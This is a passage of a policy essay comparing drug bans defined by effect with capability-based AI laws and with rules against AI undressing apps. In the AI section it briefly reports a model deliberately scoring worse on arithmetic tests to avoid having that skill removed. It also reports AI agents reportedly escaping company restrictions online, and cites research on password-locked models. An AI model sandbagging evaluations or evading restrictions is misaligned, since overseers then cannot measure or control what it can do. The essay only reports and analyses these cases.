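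A ban on a chemical family covers variants that nobody has made yet. The UK has added several families to its 1971 Act. Germany banned families in 2016 but chose not to punish people who buy or possess the drugs for their own use. Most of the 193 users, addiction workers and law enforcement officers interviewed for *Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* welcomed that choice. The law had affected the market, but they noticed little practical change for users.

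The US Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986, or Analogue Act, covers substances whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on the two strictest federal schedules. In the leading case, the government accepted that it also had to prove that the substance had a similar effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended that it would. Federal law treats such a substance as a schedule I drug, the most restricted kind, if the seller intends people to consume it. Congress did not define how similar the structures must be, so chemists may disagree in court about whether two molecules are similar enough.

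The UK's 2016 Act covers any substance, whatever its chemical structure, that can stimulate or depress the central nervous system and so affect someone's "mental functioning or emotional state". Coffee and beer meet that test, so the Act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Possessing a covered substance is a crime only in prison or with intent to supply it for its psychoactive effects.

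Ireland's test is narrower than Britain's. *New Psychoactive Substances*, a comparison of European laws, explains that the Irish definition refers to dependence, hallucinations and disturbances of behaviour or movement, and excludes minor disturbances. The British test requires neither a serious disturbance nor evidence of harm.

An editorial, *Banning Psychoactive Substances* (2015), warned that such a broad ban could obstruct psychiatric research. Parliament exempted research and health care from the ban. When the government reviewed the Act in 2018, it knew of no evidence that the ban had hindered either.

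### What prosecutors have to prove

Stephen McFadden supplied white powders to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, which sold them as "bath salts". He charged $15 a gram, and the store resold them for $30 to $70. He compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth, but he often labelled them "not for human consumption". Some of his labels listed banned drugs and stated that the product did not contain them or their analogues.

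A jury convicted McFadden under the Analogue Act. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict only if he knowingly distributed a substance with effects similar to those of a controlled drug and intended people to consume it. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew he was dealing with a controlled substance.

The opinion, hosted on FindLaw, describes two ways to prove this. Prosecutors can show that the seller knew the law controlled his product, even if he didn't know what it was. They can also show that he knew which analogue he was selling, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. The justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered.

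Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He gave the example of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. Only hydrocodone is a controlled substance, but many people who know both names could not say which one is. Someone selling a compound that a laboratory invented last year may not know it is illegal, unlike a heroin seller, who almost certainly knows that heroin is.

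JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) suggested that the ruling could make it harder to convict people who sell modified drugs. The ruling probably didn't help sellers like McFadden much, because prosecutors can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence such as concealment, and a seller who denies that his powder contains "analogues" has probably heard of the law. A shop assistant who believed the label would be much harder to convict.

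In Britain, the exemptions caused trouble. People inhale nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, from balloons to get high, but dentists also use it as an anaesthetic and caterers use it to whip cream. In August 2017, judges in Southwark and Taunton accepted that the gas was exempt as a medicinal product, and the defendants went free, according to Chemistry World's *Nitrous oxide causes UK drug law confusion*.

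Four people convicted of possessing the gas with intent to supply it then asked the Court of Appeal to overturn their convictions. One of them, Sonny Chapman, had kept 13,800 canisters in a storage unit and said they were for his catering business. In *Chapman & Ors, R v (Rev 1)* (2017), the court rejected all four applications. It held that a medicinal product must benefit health. It also held that courts must decide case by case whether a product qualifies, considering how people use it as well as what it contains, so the same gas can be a medicine in a hospital and an illegal drug at a music festival.

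The four also submitted a paper by the drug researcher David Nutt, who argued that nobody had proved the gas psychoactive as the Act defines the term. The paper did not persuade the judges. *Case Round Up*, from the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, notes that it might have persuaded them if Nutt had explained clearly how the gas does not stimulate or depress the nervous system. In 2018 the court ruled in *R v Rochester* that the gas can produce a psychoactive effect.

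Defendants who sold synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis, argued that the official tests did not prove that the drugs could affect a person's mind. Judges in several Crown Courts disagreed. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) explains that a laboratory must match each seized sample to a reference sample, and that scientists establish the effect through in-vitro tests (tests done outside the body). If nobody has tested a compound, the police must decide whether to go ahead with a prosecution once they have commissioned the tests. Under a ban by effect, Parliament does not have to name each new drug, but scientists still have to test it, just as they would have to test AI models under a law that defined dangerous AI by its abilities.

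In March 2023 the government's scientific advisers said the 2016 Act was still the right law against supplying nitrous oxide for misuse, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government plans to make nitrous oxide a controlled substance*. Ministers returned to the list anyway, adding the gas to the drugs controlled under the 1971 Act. Possessing it to get high has been a crime since November 2023.

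### The British ban in practice

Open sales ended almost at once. Six months after the Act took effect, police had identified 332 retailers that no longer sold the drugs and 31 specialist "head shops" that had closed. Many shops had stopped selling them before the law began. Of the 104 British websites that the National Crime Agency had found selling the drugs, 17 said they were moving elsewhere in the EU, and only three of the others were still active in August 2017.

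Shopkeepers were easy to find and had much to lose, because they had an address and usually sold other goods. The maximum sentence for supply was seven years, but street dealers who already sold heroin or crack faced longer sentences for those drugs. In 2017 the average prison term in England and Wales was 45 months for producing or supplying the most serious class of drugs, compared with 8 months for supplying a substance under the new Act. Selling synthetic cannabinoids as well therefore added little to the punishment these dealers risked. In Manchester, dealers appeared on the streets almost immediately, often near the former shops.

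The Home Office compared several groups before and after the Act, which took effect on 26 May 2016:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 16–59 in England and Wales who used a new substance in the past year | 0.7% (2015/16) | 0.4% (2016/17 and 2017/18) |
| The same, aged 16–24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Scottish prisoners who reported using one in prison | 11% (2015) | 18% (2017) |
| Adults in treatment for these drugs in English prisons and other secure settings | 3,609 (2015/16) | 4,816 (2016/17) |
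| Deaths involving them in England and Wales | 42 (year to April 2016) | 30 (year to April 2017) |
| Deaths involving them in Scotland | 125 | 304 |

The fall in the first row represents about 100,000 people. Use dropped from 7.7% to 4.2% in a year among people who also took other illegal drugs, and stayed at 0.1% among everyone else. The Home Office infers that people stopped because the drugs had become more expensive and harder to find, not because they objected to breaking the law. That is plausible, although 0.1% is so low that a survey could easily miss a fall in that group. An Edinburgh charity reported that over three years the price per gram had risen from £7 to £12 for synthetic cannabinoids and from £10 to £30 for stimulants.

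The drugs had also lost much of their appeal. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* attributes their popularity to their being legal, cheap, easy to buy and undetected by standard drug tests. Once they cost as much as cannabis and came from the same dealer, some young people went back to cannabis. Nobody knows how many users switched to other drugs. Overall drug use did not fall, so the Act may have changed which drugs people took more than how many people took drugs.

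The same survey showed no such change for nitrous oxide. The share of people aged 16 to 59 who had used it was about 2.3% in both 2013/14 and 2017/18. Users could still buy canisters made for whipping cream. Use of new substances among schoolchildren aged 11 to 15 did not change significantly either.

Prisoners had a reason to prefer these drugs whether or not they were legal, because random drug tests in the prisons of England and Wales did not cover them until September 2016. Someone who switched from cannabis to a synthetic version was therefore less likely to fail a test. The Act made possession in prison a crime, but the drugs remained common. In most months of later testing, more prisoners tested positive for them than for all other drugs combined.

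Homeless people fared better in some places than others. In Exeter, a charity surveyed 38 current or recent users who were, or had recently been, homeless. The share who took the drugs regularly fell from 61% in July 2016 to 25% in February 2017, which the charity attributed to rising prices and falling availability. Drug workers in another survey saw no change among vulnerable users in about half the areas it covered.

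The changes in deaths are hard to interpret. The fall from 42 to 30 deaths in England and Wales could be due to chance. In Scotland the rise came mainly from etizolam, a sedative similar to Valium, and most of those who died had also taken other drugs such as heroin or methadone. Synthetic cannabinoids had meanwhile become stronger. Samples from test purchases in Manchester were up to 700 times as strong as those from the old shops, but potency was rising in other countries too.

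The Home Office's review concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform, which campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, called the same review an admission of "extensive failure" in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018). They disagree partly about whose drug use matters most. Most occasional users took the drugs once or twice a year and were at fairly low risk, but the prisoners and homeless people the Act also aimed to protect were at much higher risk.

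Some of the improvement had begun before the Act. Telephone enquiries from doctors and nurses to the national poisons service about these drugs fell from 669 to 464 in the year before it took effect, then to 143 in the year after. Local officials had already been closing shops under consumer protection law.

Chinese controls may also have helped. Rock, Treble and Copeland (2026), in *Legislating novel psychoactive substances*, counted the drugs that toxicologists found in people who died in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. Deaths in which toxicologists found mephedrone, a stimulant, fell from 34 in 2015 to 7 in 2016. The British Act cannot easily explain this, because mephedrone had been on the UK's list since 2010 and the Act exempts drugs on the list. China banned mephedrone in 2015. Supplies of other stimulants from China probably shrank at about the same time, which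 would make the British Act look more effective than it was.

The Act did not stop chemists from inventing drugs. A British government programme identified eight substances new to the country in 2016/17, as many as the year before. Across Europe, the number of new substances reported each year fell from 101 in 2014 to 51 in 2017, and was still 50 in 2025. The European agency attributed the earlier fall to national laws and to controls and policing in China. Even if a drug is illegal to sell in Britain, a manufacturer who sells worldwide can still profit from it in countries that have not added it to their lists of banned substances.

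### Ireland and Poland

Ireland had more than 100 head shops in early 2010, and most had closed by the end of the year. The rate at which people aged 18 to 34 entered addiction treatment for the new drugs roughly halved between 2010 and 2012. In national surveys, the share of people who had used them in the past year fell from 3.5% in 2010–11 to 0.8% in 2014–15.

Critics of the Irish law point to a European poll in which the share of Irish people aged 15 to 24 who had ever tried a new synthetic drug rose from 16% in 2011 to 22% in 2014. This is weaker evidence than the national surveys, which asked about recent use, because the poll also counts people who tried a drug before the ban and never again.

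The Irish results do not prove that a ban by effect works better than a list, because the government also added about 200 substances to its list of controlled drugs in May 2010, three months before the broader law took effect. Prosecutors won only a handful of convictions under the broader law in its first five years, partly because they struggled to prove that a substance was psychoactive. The threat of prosecution may still have deterred shopkeepers.

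Poland had less lasting success. In October 2010 inspectors closed more than 1,000 shops within days. Parliament then banned "substitute drugs", meaning substances people use in place of controlled ones, and set heavy fines instead of prison sentences. Recorded poisonings fell from about 560 in 2010 to fewer than 200 in 2011, but exceeded 7,000 in 2015. Doctors had become better at reporting poisonings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise. Much of the trade had moved online, where inspectors could not stop sales just by closing shops.

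### New Zealand's attempt at a legal market

New Zealand tried to give manufacturers a reason to make safer drugs. Before 2013, businesses could sell a new drug until the government showed that it was dangerous. The *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* instead required a company to prove that a product posed "no more than a low risk of harm" before selling it. The Act made all other psychoactive products illegal unless another law already covered them.

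The government let some existing products stay on sale under interim approvals while it wrote the detailed rules. Many people objected to the shops selling them, and more than 40,000 signed a petition against testing the drugs on animals. In May 2014 Parliament cancelled every interim approval. It also barred the expert committee from using animal tests as evidence that a product was safe, but still let it use them as evidence that a product was dangerous. The government accepted animal testing for medicines but did not think recreational drugs justified it, according to Scoop's *Psychoactive Substances Amendment Act passed*.

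This made approval impossible in practice. Stewart Jessamine, a senior official at the health ministry, told the New Zealand Drug Foundation that no product could win approval without animal testing. The legal market had lasted ten months, and by the ministry's review in December 2018, nobody had applied for a licence to make or sell a product.

Medical emergencies linked to synthetic cannabinoids reportedly fell in the months after shops stopped selling them. An illegal trade then grew. Customs and police made 206 seizures of synthetic cannabinoids in 2015 and 501 in 2017, although the weight they seized showed no clear trend. Courts convicted 7 people under the Act in 2013 and 172 in 2017, of whom 43 went to prison. By the time of the review, the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths provisionally linked to these drugs.

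The ministry blamed the failure mainly on the rule about animal tests, so New Zealand never really found out whether companies would compete to make safer drugs. There is reason to doubt that they would have, because a company would have had to pay for years of tests and then compete with illegal sellers who paid for none. The episode shows how easily a legislature can turn a duty to prove safety into a complete ban by refusing to accept the available proof.

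### Banning whole chemical families

China had a better chance than Britain of stopping the drugs at their source, since there is very little evidence that anyone makes them in the UK. At first it banned them one at a time, and manufacturers switched to others. In 2018 it banned 5F-ADB, then the most common synthetic cannabinoid in British deaths. Rock and colleagues list 50 detections of 5F-ADB in 2018 and 5 in 2019, while detections of three close relatives that China had not yet banned rose from 4 to 49.

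In May 2021 China banned many structural families of synthetic cannabinoids at once. Detections of the compounds it covered fell from 100 in 2021 to 10 in 2022, and no substitute appeared on a similar scale. Toxicologists found two new compounds that the ban didn't cover, but only three times.

These figures are the best evidence that a family ban can work where a list fails, but they may miss some deaths, because coroners decide which deaths to test and some from 2022 may not have reached the database in time. British, Chinese and UN controls also came so close together that Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests. One year is too short to rule out later substitutes, and EUDA reports that European authorities have since seized vapes containing synthetic and semi-synthetic forms of cannabis.

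China had already taken the same approach to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid painkiller roughly 50 times as strong as heroin. Manufacturers had made many variants to avoid lists of banned drugs, and in May 2019 China banned the whole family. Detections of fentanyl variants in Britain had already fallen from 82 in 2017 to 17 in 2018, so the ban can explain little of the decline there. Of the 82 detections in 2017, 51 were a cluster involving carfentanil, which China had banned by name that year.

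The United States banned fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018, through a temporary order that Congress repeatedly extended. The HALT Fentanyl Act made the ban permanent in July 2025. The ban covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless another rule already lists or exempts it. Prosecutors therefore don't have to persuade a jury that two molecules are "substantially similar", as the Analogue Act requires. Opponents objected that the ban covers untested molecules, some of which may be harmless or medically useful. Congress responded in part by simplifying the rules for researchers.

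American police found about 90% fewer of these variants in 2018–19 than in 2016–17. But deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl itself, roughly doubled from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022. After China's ban, Mexican criminal groups increasingly made fentanyl themselves, using ingredients from China. EUDA notes that producers evade controls on ingredients, as they do controls on drugs, by switching to other chemicals. The family bans probably reduced the number of fentanyl variants, but most of the people who died had taken fentanyl itself, which was illegal long before those bans.

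### Did the fentanyl bans lead to nitazenes?

Nitazenes are opioids that drug company researchers developed in the 1950s but never brought to market. Some are stronger than fentanyl. Their core structure differs from fentanyl's, so the fentanyl bans do not cover them. Many researchers suspect that manufacturers turned to nitazenes because of those bans.

The timing fits reasonably well. In the British data, toxicologists found nitazenes once in 2019 and not at all in 2020, but 26 times in 2021 and 18 times in 2022. Other nitazenes may also have replaced isotonitazene after China banned it by name in 2021. British detections of isotonitazene fell from 17 in 2021 to 2 in 2022, while detections of other nitazenes rose from 9 to 16. These numbers are small, and one death can involve several nitazenes.

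Other evidence makes it less likely that manufacturers simply switched from fentanyl variants to nitazenes. The variants had almost disappeared from British deaths by 2019, two years before nitazenes became common, so any replacement was slow. The United States had banned the fentanyl family a year before China did, but American dealers mostly kept selling ordinary fentanyl. Some of the apparent growth in nitazenes also reflects better testing, since many laboratories did not look for them at first.

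The Taliban banned opium growing in Afghanistan in April 2022, which also gave European dealers a reason to look for a substitute for heroin, whether or not fentanyl variants were available. This may explain some of the later spread of nitazenes, but not their first appearance. The fentanyl bans probably influenced which new opioids manufacturers chose to make, while the demand for strong opioids had other causes.

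The UK and China both banned nitazenes as a family in 2025, but potent new opioids were still among the 50 substances that European countries reported for the first time that year. Rock and colleagues warn that such controls may push people towards more harmful drugs, and want the UK to combine the controls with measures that reduce harm to users. They also consider the UK vulnerable because the drugs on its streets depend heavily on what other governments ban and when.

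## Can a law define dangerous AI by what it can do?

A capability-based rule for AI would work much like Britain's 2016 drug law, which bans substances by their effects. It would apply to any model that can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, however little compute its training took.

If training took little compute, compute thresholds would miss dangerous models, which would push legislators towards rules based on capability. Byrnes's guess of about 2 × 10²² operations for a new kind of AI is far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It is also below the 10²³ operations that the European Commission uses as a rough guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

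### Capability in existing law

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them. The Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

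The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists the criteria for designation, including a model's size, training data, training compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The European Commission advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities. Training compute would no longer be a strong predictor if a small training run could produce a very capable model.

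The Act can therefore reach a cheap model in principle, but it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to in 2030, when it may no longer meet that threshold.

American states have mostly kept using training compute to decide which models to regulate. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires the largest developers to publish how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, at first also covered models likely to do as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute, but legislators dropped that clause before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly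 because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Another California law of 2025 does define AI by what it can do. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" through humanlike conversation. Many ordinary products might meet that test, so the law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants, much as the British drug law exempts coffee and beer. The definition is workable because companies advertise these products and the duties are fairly light, such as telling users they are talking to a machine. A crime punishable by prison would need a more precise definition.

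### A ban with a list of warning signs

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, carries prison sentences. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most kinds of mental work, and systems that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

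The wording had already changed by then. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary of the bill, the first definition covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article opposing the bill, says there are six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get around restrictions in order to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

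Nobody could legally develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Someone who had downloaded such a model could therefore break the law by keeping the file. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

A separate part of the bill uses a compute threshold. It would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell these systems. The pause would not apply to a model trained on a gaming PC, but the ban on precursors still would.

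*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. A more modest 2025 U.S. Senate bill would set up government testing, including blind evaluations. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises legislation, this bill defines superintelligence by ability but the "advanced" systems it covers by compute, at more than 10²⁶ operations, so the testers would look for dangerous abilities only in models that had been expensive to train.

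### From the wording to a conviction

Suppose Congress banned the release of any model that can break into a well-defended company network. Officials would have to choose a test, set the score above which release is illegal, find the models, test them and prove what their makers knew.

Hacking is one of the easier abilities to test, because a model either gets into a practice network or doesn't. Testers can't have people build a real biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions and harmless laboratory tasks. Deception is even harder to define. Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, sometimes misled other players, and most chatbots can write a convincing lie on request.

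A model's measured capability depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model succeeds in 5% of independent attempts, it will usually fail a test that allows only one. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 attempts and over 99% in 100. Legislators would have to set the number of attempts and the time, tools and computing budget for each, or leave that to an agency.

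Finding the model may be the hardest step in enforcing a law based on capability. A developer can tell before training begins whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, and large runs leave traces in chip orders and electricity bills. A capability appears only in the finished model. If the developer trained it at home, officials will probably learn about it only when someone publishes it, sells it or does harm with it. They could not test every published model thoroughly, since Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, hosted over two million by late 2025.

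Once officials have a model, they can prove that it has an ability by getting it to succeed, but failed attempts don't prove that it lacks the ability. If they see no success in 300 attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 10,000 successes.

People can also make a finished model more capable. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, access to tools and programs that split a task into steps. They measured each gain by the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. For most techniques that increase was more than fivefold, and for some it was more than 20-fold. A 20-fold gain could make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵,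 twice the EU's figure, but only on tasks where the technique helps.

Later work showed how quickly this can happen. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 data-centre chips, and made it reason for longer before answering. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from about 27% to 57%. If a government had certified the original model as too weak to be dangerous, that finding could have been out of date within half an hour.

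Some models also perform differently when they are being tested. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of arithmetic questions. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34% after it read a document saying its developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Volkswagen similarly cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars. Prosecutors could prove intent in that case because engineers had written the software that recognised a test, but a model can learn to underperform without anyone intending it.

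Testers can partly overcome this by training the model to use its full ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. But testers need the weights to do this, and they need examples of success, which they may not have for a task that no human can do.

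Finally, prosecutors may have to prove that the maker knew what the AI could do. American gun law offers a close parallel because it defines a machine gun by its ability to fire automatically. The defendant in *Staples v. United States* (1994) owned a rifle that someone had altered so that it could fire automatically, but he said it had never done so for him. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made it a machine gun. One of its reasons was the severe penalty of up to ten years in prison.

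The Sanders bill would also punish recklessness, which usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. This would cover a developer who saw worrying test results and released the model anyway. A hobbyist who never ran a test could more plausibly deny knowing of any risk, so the law would give developers a reason not to test unless it also required testing.

Even a large company may not know what its systems are doing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what they had done.

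### How a model differs from a drug

Drug prosecutors face some of the same problems, but they have a more stable object to test.

| Question | Synthetic drug | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What does a laboratory measure? | The compound's action on receptors in cells | Success on sample tasks, with particular prompts and tools |
| How long does the result hold? | For every later sample of the same compound | Until someone fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools |
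| What does the user contribute? | Dose, tolerance and other drugs | Instructions, skill, tools and computing power |
| Does the effect have lawful uses? | Some, mainly in medicine, research and exempt products | Usually many, since security testers also need to break into networks |
| What can show the seller's knowledge? | Labels, prices and concealment | Test records, advertising and messages, if there are any |

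A forensic scientist can match a seized powder to a reference sample and rely on earlier tests of that compound. Officials could identify an exact copy of an AI model even more easily, by computing a digital fingerprint of the file. But changing just one of the model's billions of weights changes the fingerprint and almost never affects what the model can do. Avoiding a match is harder for a chemist, who needs a laboratory to alter a molecule and may lose the effect that customers pay for.

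AI is easier to test than drugs in one respect, because scientists can run thousands of copies of a model in a sealed computer system but cannot ethically give an unknown drug to thousands of people. A government laboratory could therefore gather far more evidence about one model than Home Office scientists could about one drug, but much of that evidence would apply only to the version tested.

### Would a ban come too late?

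Some lawyers object to any ban that defines dangerous AI by its outcome. They argue that nobody can show a violation until the forbidden system exists, and that companies will meanwhile build systems that fall just short of the definition, as multinationals avoid tax while staying within the letter of the law.

The objection about timing is strong for superintelligence, because a court might be unable to enforce anything against a system that could disempower humanity, or against its owner. The objection is much weaker for an ability such as writing fraudulent emails, because the first few violations would do limited damage and the state could still punish them.

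Guns are again an example of how a product can stay just below a legal line. A bump stock is an attachment that lets a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that a rifle with a bump stock is not a machine gun, because the trigger still has to reset before each shot. AI companies could likewise avoid a forbidden score without making a model much safer, for instance by choosing a weak test. But it would be harder to aim just below a capability limit than just below a compute limit, because companies choose the amount of compute in advance and can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do.

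Supporters of a ban can answer both objections by moving the line to an earlier warning sign, as Sanders and Casar do with their list of precursors. A company that goes slightly over such a line has not yet built superintelligence. But an earlier line also bans more harmless or useful systems. Reason points out that the sponsors describe current models as able to automate research and hack into computers, so their bill would apparently outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors may accept that result, but their bill would then ban much more than superintelligence.

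The faster AI improves, the further ahead of the danger the warning sign needs to be. Reason cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At twice the speed, a margin that once gave officials a year to respond would give them six months.

Officials could also have some discretion to punish evasion. Since 2013 the UK has had a general anti-abuse rule that lets its tax authority cancel the benefit of schemes that nobody could reasonably consider reasonable. A similar rule for AI could stop a company from splitting a forbidden system into two lawful halves. It would suit fines and licences better than prison sentences, since people need to know in advance what is a crime.

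Another answer is to make the developer prove that a model is safe. Under a mild version in the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. A stricter version could become a complete ban, as in New Zealand, where drug makers had to prove low risk but could not use the evidence they needed. AI developers would be in a similar position if regulators demanded proof that a model lacked a dangerous ability, because failed attempts to elicit the ability do not prove that it is absent.

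Cheap training causes the most trouble for a licensing system when regulators have to define which models need a licence. A threshold based on training compute would miss models that are cheap to train. Under a capability threshold, officials would have to find and test a model before they could show that its maker needed a licence. They could avoid this by requiring a licence from anyone who offers a general-purpose model to more than a certain number of users, which is easier to observe, but that would leave out private use.

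Under strict liability, which applies whether or not the maker took reasonable care, officials would not have to prove what the maker knew. They would still have to identify the maker and show what the model could do. A company unsure whether its model exceeded the legal limit would have reason to keep the model's capabilities well below it. *Staples* suggests that American judges would hesitate to read strict liability into a crime with a 20-year sentence unless Congress clearly required it. Civil penalties would face less resistance, but they would do little to deter a hobbyist with no money and no business to lose.

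## Have use rules worked against AI undressing apps?

Lawmakers have already banned undressing apps, which use AI to make fake sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, from ordinary photographs. These apps are the closest existing test of rules on use, because the image models behind them run on a home computer and nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. By late 2026, the tools were harder to find in app stores, and one mainstream chatbot had largely stopped making such images. But most of the large undressing websites were still running, and little had changed for people who run the models themselves.

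### How the trade works

Developers typically build undressing tools on general-purpose image models with published weights. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) explains that these models learned from huge collections of web images, including pornography and pictures published without consent. By lightly fine-tuning a model on a handful of photographs, users can make a small add-on file that lets the model reproduce a particular person's face or body. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 add-ons depicting real people on public websites since late 2022.

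Most customers use a website that runs the model for them. They upload a photograph, get a few free images and then pay as little as $1 for each additional one. In March 2026 the institute found 181 such sites, which together had about 40 million visitors a month. Many of the sites pay commission to people who bring in customers. One claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commission, at up to 40% of sales. If that is true, customers who arrived this way spent at least $6.5 million.

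The trade depends on fewer businesses than the number of sites suggests. Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, served 58% of the 181 sites. Namecheap, which had registered most of the booter addresses police seized in 2022, registered 36%. The institute does not suggest that either company knew what these customers were doing. It also examined 28 busy sites closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that appeared to share an operator. The operators are hard to trace, since four in five sites hid their owner's name and none of the 14 companies the institute identified was registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

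### Punishing people who make or share the images

On 6 February 2026, it became a crime in England and Wales to make a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. Sharing one was already a crime. Parliament had passed the new offence in 2025, but the government had not brought it into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* attributes the decision to do so to the scandal over the chatbot Grok. Asking someone else to make an image is also an offence, and Kangs Solicitors notes that this applies even if nobody makes it.

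This rule on requests covers a common kind of abuse. In 43% of the posts that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected from one anonymous message board, users asked a stranger to undress the person in a photograph. People who can run a model at home therefore make these images for people who can't, often for praise rather than money.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private.

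Police are much more likely to catch a person who uses a company's tool than one who runs a model on a home computer. Masnick (2026) writes on the website Techdirt that police have arrested people for using Grok to make child abuse images, in some cases because the social network X had reported them. When someone runs a model at home, there is no provider to report them. They may still attract attention if they publish the images, as many do to humiliate the person depicted, but by then the victim has already suffered the harm.

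Some users of undressing apps tell one another that what they do is legal. One compared it to editing a picture in Photoshop and argued that the naked version does not really exist. If they believe that, publicity about the new offences might deter them, as the National Crime Agency's advertisements apparently deterred young customers of booters.

### Making platforms take images down

The Take It Down Act also requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image, and any duplicates, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

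The FTC almost immediately invoked the duty in warning letters to 12 undressing services. It wrote that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal, and it urged them to comply at once. But the FTC said it had not formally determined that anyone had violated the Act.

A removal duty is a weak tool against these companies. A service could add a request form, answer requests promptly and go on making images. A victim also can't ask for an image to be removed until she knows it exists. The duty is better suited to social networks, where it can stop an image from spreading through a school or workplace.

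The UK has also passed a 48-hour removal rule, with personal criminal liability for those who fail to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The EU has no fixed deadline. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, which is a broad description. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to an undressing tool beside their portrait or biography. A duty to remove images does not help these 22, because the pages link visitors to a tool for making images that may not exist yet.

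### Grok in January 2026

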